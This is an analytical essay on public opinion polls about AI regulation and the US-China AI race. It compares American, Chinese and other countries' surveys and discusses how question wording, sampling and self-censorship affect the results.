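| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
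| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | The bigger risk is letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" | The bigger risk is strict rules "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% to 33%, with 23% not sure |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Not having stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
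| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity | 78% to 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

A majority favored caution in every poll. The AI Policy Institute, a sponsor, wants that result, and people who join opt-in panels may differ from other voters. But a Fox News poll that sampled randomly from a national voter file found an equally large majority, so neither the sponsor nor the sample is likely to be the main explanation.

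The polls on leadership and the polls on caution can both be right. If 72% of the public rate American leadership above the midpoint and 80% prefer careful development, at least 52% must hold both views. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

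Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, rejected the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She thought Americans could be more humane about AI even though China was developing it too. Many people could agree with her and still be pleased to see their country lead in AI.

People who prefer caution may be worried about different dangers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Those humans could include criminals, the Chinese government or the US government. Distrust of AI companies may matter too, since 74% had little or no trust in their leaders.

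### How the wording changes the answer

The majorities for caution are largest when the poll question least emphasizes losing to China. Quinnipiac mentioned only that standards might slow AI development. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 report lists slower innovation among the costs it put to voters, along with several dangers of AI, but not losing the lead to China. Its 78% is therefore good evidence that voters dislike having no regulation, but little evidence of what they would do if regulation helped China.

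The Fox News poll mentioned China only as a reason to go fast, so voters could choose careful development and still assume that America would stay ahead. When Napolitan News Service told respondents that strict regulation might let China become the world leader, they favored caution by just 10 points.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because Napolitan asked which risk was bigger rather than which policy people wanted, and it described the regulations as "strict". The question may also have been hard to follow. Almost a quarter of respondents weren't sure, and Napolitan reports that Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk (48% to 42%), although Republicans usually oppose regulation more. With samples of this size, that six-point difference could also be chance.

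America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The poll may overstate the change, because people who hear a warning between two identical questions can guess which answer the pollster expects. A survey experiment would avoid this problem by giving the warning only to randomly chosen respondents.

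The wording of the cautious option matters just as much. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, caution meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who most feared China had good reason to choose it. In 2026, the mandatory standards came with a promise of guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, while the alternative left users solely responsible for illegal activity, so few people would find the two options equally attractive.

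Voters' choices also depend on which alternatives the pollster offers. In the same 2026 poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure, and the two give very different impressions of how many Americans want to halt AI.

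The age gap in attitudes to AI seems to reverse when a question mentions China. When Fox News asked in December 2025 about staying ahead of countries like China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour rapid progress. In May 2026, it asked whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation, without mentioning China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88% of the older group chose protecting the public, compared with 66% of the younger group.

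Older Americans may care more about both safety and China, which would fit Pew's finding that they care most about American leadership. But the change might have nothing to do with China, because speed and regulation are different subjects. People can want AI to develop slowly without wanting the government to slow it. In the December poll, where most voters favored caution, 28% thought the technology industry itself should oversee AI, more than chose Congress or state governments.

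### Who Americans think is ahead

Voters who agree to risk America's lead in AI may not think the country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% of people said China was ahead, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. For the 36%, "losing the lead to China" would describe something that has already happened. Some of them may choose safety because they see no lead to lose, while others may want to race to catch up.

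A 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First found nearly the opposite. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 51% of Americans polled thought the United States was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% didn't know. The headline refers to the other countries, where people were in most cases more likely to name China.

Public First's three American figures add up to 100%, so it apparently didn't let people say that the countries were level. This explains some of the difference from Pew's results, but not most of it. If everyone who told Pew that the two countries were about equal had chosen the United States instead, it would have had 30% to China's 36%. If enough of the unsure had also chosen the United States to bring their share down to Public First's 25%, it would have led China 38% to 36%.

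Chance isn't a plausible explanation either. According to GZERO Media (2026), Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, or about 1,200 in each if the sample was split evenly. A random sample of that size would usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure.

Public First may have surveyed a different kind of American. If it used online volunteers, for instance, they might use AI more than the average person does. But in Pew's survey, only 16% of chatbot users put the United States ahead, compared with 9% of non-users, and 36% of both groups named China. The highest figure for the United States in any group Pew reports is 18%, among men, so an unusual mix of men, Republicans and chatbot users could not have produced 51%.

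The remaining explanations are differences in the questions, or differences between the samples that Pew's categories don't capture. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, Public First asked about capability and innovation. Americans might think of OpenAI and Silicon Valley when asked about innovation, and of Chinese factories and robots when asked which country is more advanced. Nobody has tested this by asking each question to a random half of one sample. Until someone does, it is risky to say that Americans believe either country is ahead. Pew's sample is better documented, and its large share of unsure people suggests that many Americans have no settled opinion.

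Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead in AI, by 43% to 30%, and much less likely to think American leadership is very or extremely important. The same was true of women compared with men. These are group averages, so Democrats who believe China is ahead could still be keener on leading than other Democrats. But the results give little support to the idea that telling people China is winning will make them want to race.

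The order of the questions may also have affected Pew's results. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to compare the United States with China immediately before asking how important it was to lead. The question about leadership didn't name a rival, but most people probably had one in mind.

### Safety rules at home and agreements with China

Almost all of these pollsters asked people to choose between American speed and American caution. In the worked model, that is the choice between racing and holding back alone, which omits the outcome where both countries hold back. Voters who want strict rules at home might welcome or oppose an agreement with China.

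Americans seem divided. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, but only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while 49% preferred it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence, although 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first. Republicans in particular may find it easier to support rules for American companies than rules that another government has a say in.

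Fox asked about other countries in general. When the Chicago Council asked about China, 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement over limiting its power, up from 40% a year earlier. Two-thirds of Democrats favoured cooperation, compared with only a third of Republicans. But 68% of all respondents also supported a ban on selling China sensitive high-tech products, so many Americans apparently want better relations with China while still denying it the best chips.

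Some cautious voters may also want the United States to set the safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to impose tough testing and safety rules that would keep every country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, the more popular option assumes that the United States is ahead and can impose its rules on everyone else.

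### How much of the conditional belief the polls measure

People who hold the conditional belief expect AI to be good if America develops it first. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the reverse. Quinnipiac didn't ask them to assume that either country had won, so some of the 53% might be more hopeful if they were sure America would win. Still, pessimism this common makes it unlikely that most people who want America to lead simply look forward to what American AI will bring.

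RAND's two questions come closest to measuring the conditional belief, because they cover both an American and a Chinese lead. Since 72% gave high ratings to each, at least 44% of the sample gave high ratings to both, and the share could be as high as 72%. But some of these people may not hold the conditional belief. Someone who expects AI to do harm whoever builds it might still want America to lead to limit the damage, and could answer 10 to both questions.

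The forced-choice polls count against the strongest version of the belief, that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe. Voters who would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for stricter rules can't think that lead is the worst possible outcome, if they accept the question's premise. But they may doubt that stricter rules would put China ahead, or they may imagine a lead of a few months in a commercial contest. To rule out those readings, a pollster would have to specify how long China would lead and what it would gain.

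Most of these polls had no question about trust. America's New Majority Project found that only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in Chinese compliance. An agreement might still be possible without that much trust, because in the worked model, at the higher danger level, a country needs only about a 36% chance that its rival will hold back. It is unknown how many Americans would put the chance that high.

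## What is known about Chinese public opinion

Pollsters have often asked Americans about beating China in AI, but they have hardly ever asked Chinese people the equivalent question. The evidence on Chinese opinion comes mostly from surveys about national security, relations with the United States and the benefits of AI. In those surveys, most people think the United States wants to hold China back, and they rate the rivalry as a bigger threat than AI that escapes human control. They are also much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans.

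### The rival ranks above the technology

CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) comes closest to comparing the two fears. CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed 2,000 adults in mainland China online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table gives some of the results.

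| Threat to China | Average score | Rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 1 |
| International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 | 2 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 3 |
| The situation in the Taiwan Strait | 3.23 | 4 |
| Use of AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 13 |
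| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 16 |

About 6 in 10 people rated competition with the United States a high or very high threat, compared with about 3 in 10 for uncontrolled AI. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The ranking suggests that Chinese people fear the rival country more than AI. If the ranking measured how dangerous people think AI is, it would discourage anyone who hopes a shared fear of AI will bring the two countries together.

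But nuclear war came second to last, below an item that included drug smuggling, and hardly anyone can think that a nuclear war would harm China less than drug smuggling. People evidently also considered how likely each threat was, or how soon it might arrive. Someone who gave uncontrolled AI a 2 may believe it would be a catastrophe but not expect it for fifty years.

The question was also about threats to China, so some people may have scored loss of control lower than they would have if CISS had asked about threats to humanity.

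The top item, "US-China strategic competition", isn't specifically about AI and could refer to tariffs or a war over Taiwan as well as chips. When CISS asked for the most important factor in relations between the two countries, 52% chose economic and trade interests and only 8% chose technological competition. The fear of a technological blockade is more closely related to AI competition, but people can worry about losing access to American chips without caring who builds superintelligence first.

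CISS also didn't ask respondents to choose between the two fears, whereas several American pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that required a choice between safety and innovation. Chinese respondents preferred safety, though less strongly than people in most of the other countries.

### Rivalry with room for cooperation

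When CISS asked about American strategy, 78.84% of respondents agreed that the United States was "attempting to contain China's development and rise". Only 13% thought it wanted healthy competition, and 15% thought it wanted to cooperate so that both countries would prosper. Some respondents had first read news reports as part of an experiment, which may have changed these figures a little.

Respondents still saw room for the two countries to work together. Trade scored highest, at 3.31 out of 5, followed by exchanges between people, international security and technological innovation. Climate change and public health scored lower.

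The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University found a similar combination of views in a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026 (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026, *Threat and Opportunity*). Of those surveyed, 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a pilot survey the previous summer. But 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, compared with 29% for education.

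However, a common interest in innovation does not imply support for limiting it. People who want to buy Nvidia's chips or do research with American universities could say yes to the question but might still oppose an agreement to slow AI down.

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports on telephone interviews with 1,002 mainland adults between April and June 2025. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China, but 61% wanted their government to cooperate with it or limit its power as appropriate. Another 23% preferred only friendly cooperation, and 15% preferred only limiting American power. In *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, Smeltz and Dong report that 60% of Americans favoured the same mixed approach to China.

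Chinese and American respondents differed more about leadership. In China, 41% wanted their country to be the world's dominant leader and 48% preferred to share leadership. Among Americans, who last answered the question in 2023, 22% wanted dominance and 66% preferred to share. Chinese respondents were also more likely than Americans to call technology and innovation a very important source of their country's influence (76% to 62%).

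Xi objects to any single country dominating AI, but 41% of Chinese people apparently wouldn't mind if China dominated the world. The survey question was about leadership in general, so the result doesn't show that the same share wants China to control the most powerful AI, though it does make it harder to argue that only Americans want their country to come first.

People's views of the balance of power also seem to affect what they want from relations with the United States. In the telephone survey, 32% of those who thought the United States had the stronger economy wanted friendly cooperation, compared with 23% of all respondents. Among those who thought China's was stronger, 25% wanted to limit American power, compared with 15% of all respondents. This fits the idea that China's interest in restraint may fade as it catches up. But nationalists may simply be more likely both to think highly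 of China's economy and to want to limit American power.

The Chinese public's confidence in China's position is already high. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that Zeller said at the Asia Society that the Chinese public believes it lives in "a G2 world", in which only China and the United States rank at the top, and expects Americans to accept this.

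Opinion can also change quickly. Kafura and colleagues were still conducting their phone survey when China and the United States announced a trade deal on 12 May 2025. After the announcement, the share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%, and support for friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The survey reached different people before and after the deal, which could account for some of the change. Still, if the Chinese government wanted an agreement on AI, public hostility to the United States probably wouldn't prevent one.

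### Enthusiasm for AI, and what may lie behind it

In a survey of 1,000 people in each of five countries by the public relations firm Edelman, 54% of respondents in China embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it (*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, 2025). In the United States, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. Respondents could call themselves resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate. Edelman counted the first two answers as rejecting AI and the last two as embracing it, so some of the Americans counted as rejecting AI only said they were hesitant.

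Other answers showed a similar gap. In China, 87% said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. When asked about generative AI, 26% of Chinese respondents and 54% of Americans thought it would leave people like them behind rather than benefit them. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that young Americans are much more likely than young Chinese people to call AI's dangers "very serious".

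Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. These students don't represent the Chinese public, and they answered before any of today's leading models existed, but many of them may later influence Chinese policy.

Of the students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the low ranking is not unique to China. The two groups differed more over a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. About 35% of the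 students supported one, compared with 51% to 61% of Americans in 2023 polls.

The students were optimistic about AI, but most also supported regulation and cooperation. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without US-China cooperation. Many people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. This tendency probably lowered the 60.7% figure, because students had to disagree to show support for cooperation, but it may have raised the 80% who expected more good than harm.

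Of these findings, the students' answer about cooperation is closest to the reasoning in an assurance game. Players in that game also need to know whether the other side will cooperate, but Corvino and Li didn't ask whether the students expected the United States to do so.

Enthusiasm for AI can also come from fear. In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian traces it partly to the late 1990s, when more than 24 million Chinese workers lost jobs in state industry while others suddenly grew rich. Many concluded that they had to seize each new opportunity before it disappeared, an attitude the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who takes such a course out of fear may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, and Qian points out that most survey questions can't distinguish this person from a real optimist.

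Qian finds a national version of the same fear in a saying that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten". Chinese students learn that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers then humiliated the country. This story could make people want to race even if they never think about a finish line, because fear of defeat would motivate them more than hope of victory. But none of these surveys included a question about whether people apply the lesson to AI.

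### How far to trust the answers

Most of these surveys were online. CISS matched its sample to the census by sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, and Zeller and colleagues set similar quotas for members of a commercial panel. Online surveys will still exaggerate enthusiasm for AI if panel members are unusually comfortable with technology, but this may happen in both countries.

The telephone survey avoided this problem by calling random mobile numbers, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Its respondents were as negative about the United States as those in the online surveys, so online sampling probably isn't the main reason for the hostility. No similar check exists for Edelman's figures on AI. But Qian cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Sampling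 alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out, because it could affect every survey in the same way. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li note that their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were political, and that the students' answers to both matched the government's preferences.

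Pressure to give politically safe answers probably affects some questions more than others. Chinese officials regularly accuse the United States of containment, so agreeing with them is safe, and the true share who believe this could be lower than 78.84%. Enthusiasm for AI is also safe, since spreading AI through the economy is government policy. Fear of seeming disloyal is a less convincing explanation for the low score that uncontrolled AI received, because Chinese leaders also warn about loss of control.

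Researchers can estimate self-censorship with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, although no one has said which statements they agree with. If 80% agree when asked directly, people are probably overstating their agreement by about 20 points. Political scientists using this method in China have generally found less support for the Communist Party than direct questions suggest. None of the surveys described here reports a list experiment on AI or the United States.

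People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Edelman asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. For the 11 groups it asked about in both countries, American trust ranged from 27% for chief executives and online influencers to 71% for friends and family. Chinese trust ranged only from 80% to 88%, with influencers at 84%, almost as high as scientists. Some Chinese respondents may have given high ratings to everything, including AI.

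Statistical tests can show whether a scale works the same way across countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) applied them to questions about military AI in nine countries and found that a single overall score could not be used to compare national averages directly. Edelman reports no such test for its measure of trust in AI.

The state can also influence which questions pollsters ask. In China, Edelman left out its questions about political leanings and about whether people trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI. CISS describes its survey as an "unfiltered" view of Chinese opinion, but one of its stated objectives is to explain China's policy positions to the world. One of the 17 threats listed in the survey was a "technological blockade" against China, a phrase that implies hostile intent.

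Even people who answer honestly can only draw on what they have heard. About 80% of CISS's respondents learned about other countries from news reports, and the Chinese state controls the news. Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. A list experiment couldn't correct for this because it measures what people privately believe, not what they would believe with freer access to information.

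### The missing question

No survey appears to have asked matching questions in China and the United States about what would happen if the other side developed the most powerful AI first. RAND asked about a Chinese lead, but nobody seems to have asked Chinese people about an American one. Pew Research Center (2026) put its questions about the AI race only to Americans, and GZERO Media's list of the countries in Public First's poll doesn't include China. GovAI (2019), which ran an early American survey, said it intended to run more in China and elsewhere.

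The closest match is the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each country. Chinese and American respondents answered the same questions about AI's benefits, loss of control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity. They also said how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Researchers could use these answers to check whether Chinese people who distrust the United States worry more about AI. But none of the measures Jungherr and colleagues describe concerns who develops AI first, so a link between distrust and worry wouldn't show that people's hopes for AI depend on China winning.

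Claims that Chinese people hold the conditional belief are therefore inferences, while RAND's questions give at least a rough indication of whether Americans hold it. The inference usually starts from two facts, that Chinese people are hopeful about AI and that they see the United States as a threat. But someone could hold both views and still expect AI to be good whoever builds it.

Edelman's results even count slightly against the inference. In October 2025, American companies had the best models, yet most Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI. If they thought AI would be good only if China got it first, more of them should have been uneasy. But they may have been thinking of the Chinese AI products they use every day, or expecting China to overtake the United States. CISS's respondents expected China's capacity for technological innovation to improve quickly.

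The clearest fear in these surveys is that the American government will hold back China's development. This differs from fearing what American AI would do to the world. People who fear being held back might welcome an AI agreement that relaxed the chip controls, but reject one that kept China in second place.

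## How people in other countries see the contest

In most countries, neither the government nor any company could win the AI race. Citizens there may still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, or the reverse, and a loss of control over AI would hurt them as much as anyone. Many also worry about depending on foreign AI, whichever country wins.

### Thinking a country is ahead and trusting it

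*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on Public First's poll of 15 countries. Just over half of Americans thought their own country was ahead in AI, and majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam agreed. In the other 11 countries, which include Canada, Britain and France, more people named China than the United States. Only 23% of Germans thought the United States was ahead.

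The Next Web reports a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries, which is probably too strong. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) says only that at least 40% of respondents in Canada, Britain and France named China. If enough respondents didn't know, 40% would be enough to put China first, but it would not be a majority.

People who named China were wrong about the best models, but they may have been thinking of robots or cheap open models.

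Public First also asked whose models people trusted. It calculated net trust by subtracting the share who distrusted a country's models from the share who trusted them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8. People trusted models from their own country most.

Net scores don't show how many people have no view. According to The Next Web, 19% of non-Americans distrusted American models. If that figure and the +16 come from roughly the same people, about 35% trusted American models and almost half neither trusted nor distrusted them. China's −8 could mean that 10% trusted its models and 18% distrusted them, or that 35% trusted them and 43% distrusted them. The Next Web reports that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so the second pair is probably closer.

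People who think China's engineers are ahead may still distrust its models, because trust depends on what they expect the models' makers, and the government above them, to do with users' data and with any power over users. A French hospital manager could consider a Chinese model the best available and still refuse to let it read patients' records. In the worked model, a belief about who is ahead changes a country's estimated chance of winning, while distrust changes how bad it expects the rival's victory to be. Public First didn't ask whether people trust a government to keep an agreement, which is the kind of trust that matters most for coordination.

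Japan's first place also suggests that people were judging the country more than its AI. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), 89% of Australians trusted Japan to act responsibly in the world, compared with 31% for the United States and 28% for China. Australia wasn't in Public First's poll, but if people in other countries feel the same way about Japan, they may trust Japanese AI without knowing anything about it.

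### Whom people trust to write the rules

Trust in a country's models is different from trust in its government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

A year later, China appeared to have overtaken both the United States and the EU in trust to regulate AI. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries in the first half of 2026. In the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about this, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China's state broadcaster, CGTN, quickly published the result in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's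 latest survey* (2026), which gives the number of countries and regions as 12.

Most of the reversal could come from the choice of countries. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025 were EU members, while those that favored China in 2026 include Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. But some of the reversal may be real. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and Associated Press' *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026) describes a similar shift in general opinion. Either way, these countries disagree about which superpower they would rather see in charge of AI.

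### An experiment in seven countries

These polls measure trust in countries, but not what kind of rules people want. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, ran the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* to find out. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared imaginary proposals for regulating AI that varied in three ways:

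- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would work at either the national or the international level.

That makes eight possible proposals. The survey software drew two different ones at random, and respondents picked the one they preferred and rated each from 1 to 7. Each respondent did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

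On average across the other two features, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If a proposal's purpose made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

The gap somewhat understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. For the overall figure to reach 56%, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time, and innovation about 40%, when the purposes differed.

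The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. Across all seven countries, people slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The table shows how the countries differed.

| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, by a little | International |
| China | Safety, but possibly by chance | Government | National |
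| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

The overall preference for safety is solid. Only about 61% of respondents passed a strict attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among them. The figures for single countries are less certain. In India, the pollster reached so few people with little education that it weighted some of them up to 17 times as heavily as an average respondent. In China, the preference for safety falls just short of statistical significance, but reaches it if every respondent counts equally.

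None of the proposals mentioned a rival, so the experiment is better evidence of what people want from regulation than of what they would give up to get it.

Policymakers may also want something different. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among respondents who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those who had none of these.

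### Why China and the United States stand apart

Respondents in five countries wanted international rules, while those in the two leading AI powers did not. Lundgren and Tallberg link this difference to countries' competitive positions, as researchers have also done for attitudes to trade and the environment. On this account, people in a leading country have more to lose from shared rules.

The explanation fits the split between the two powers and everyone else, but it poorly fits the difference between those two. American companies have the best models, so by this explanation Americans should be the most reluctant to share control. Chinese respondents were more opposed, although China is behind and, in the worked model, would gain more from an agreement. Judging by Pew's June 2026 survey, many Americans don't believe their country has a lead to protect. British respondents preferred international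 rules, although Lundgren and Tallberg also class Britain as a leading AI power.

Confidence in one's own government might explain part of the Chinese result, since Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government over firms. It can't explain all of it, because Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans, yet Indians were the ones who preferred international rules.

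Distrust of the rival looks like a more promising explanation. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li ran parallel surveys in China and the United States and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the other country's least. When Chinese and American respondents read "international level", they may have thought of rules made with the rival, while Germans may have thought of the European Union. The results for war fit this idea, because respondents in most countries wanted international rules most strongly there, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national ones.

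An earlier conjoint experiment suggests that the two publics don't object to international rules as such. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in mid-2024. The proposed agreements varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how strong enforcement was and which problem they covered. People preferred agreements with many members, and in each country they favoured the United Nations as leader over alternatives including the United States and China. The results are preliminary, and because every proposal was international, respondents could not choose national rules instead. Still, the results suggest that answers to questions about "international" regulation depend on who people think will run it.

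General attitudes to sovereignty may also matter. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether respondents' countries should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. If fewer people in China and the United States agree, their countries' lead in AI has little to do with their views on AI rules. Comparing people with the same attitude to sovereignty across the seven countries would help separate the two explanations.

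The choice between national and international regulation was also artificial. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that people want both when they don't have to pick one. Chinese respondents who chose national rules may therefore also be willing to accept international ones.

### Fear of a winner and fear of dependence

People outside the United States and China who fear a victory by one of them have a reason to help the other win. Others fear depending on whichever country wins, and their remedy is to build some AI at home, buy from several suppliers or rely on open models that nobody can switch off.

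The difference in net trust between American and Chinese models in Public First's survey suggests that many people would mind a Chinese victory more than an American one. But more than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, which is a reason to be wary of American companies too. It is unclear how strong this wariness is, since most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

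Many also fear AI itself. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries. CISS's Chinese respondents ranked rivalry above AI. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because concern about AI development includes concern about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in Pew's 37 countries, more people expected AI to lead to job losses than to job growth. But many of Public First's respondents also said AI taking control was a major source of anxiety.

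In the worked model, people in other countries have a reason to want restraint. A third country is exposed to the same catastrophe as the racers but cannot win the prize. Suppose it would get 0 if either superpower won and would share in the benefits if both held back. It would then want both to hold back even at the lower risks of 2% and 5%, where each superpower prefers to race. However, its own restraint would not change the outcome.

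*China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, quotes Public First as finding majority support for a pause on AI development in nearly every country it polled, as the model would predict. But support for a pause can shrink when pollsters offer a milder alternative, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's American poll.

Poorer countries may also have more to lose from a pause. In the same Public First poll, Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, though worry is high in the West. People who expect AI to make their country richer may worry more about going without it than about who builds it.

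### Whether other governments join the race

Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that there are two contests. The United States and China are competing to be first, and for them Späth accepts much of the race narrative. Other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the most advanced models, because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. But almost none of these states can control every step from chips to software, so they have to choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Späth thinks most states waste effort on a frontier competition they can't win.

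This advice depends on open models continuing to catch up. If American companies succeed in stopping others from training on their models' answers, or if China restricts its own open models, countries that chose to follow may fall much further behind than they planned.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains how other countries' choices depend on what the United States and China think they are competing for. If the two powers treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with trusted partners, and other countries will have to pick a patron and prove they can guard its secrets. If the two powers mainly want to sell AI, a country with something to trade can buy from both. The hardest case is a mixture, in which the United States restricts its best systems and China offers cheaper ones freely. A country that takes the Chinese offer could regret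 it if the American systems later turn out to be essential to its security.

The European Union is trying both to compete in the AI race and to slow it. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the race was far from over and announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In her State of the Union speech in September 2026, she backed the call for a slowdown. The News International reports that she promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies.

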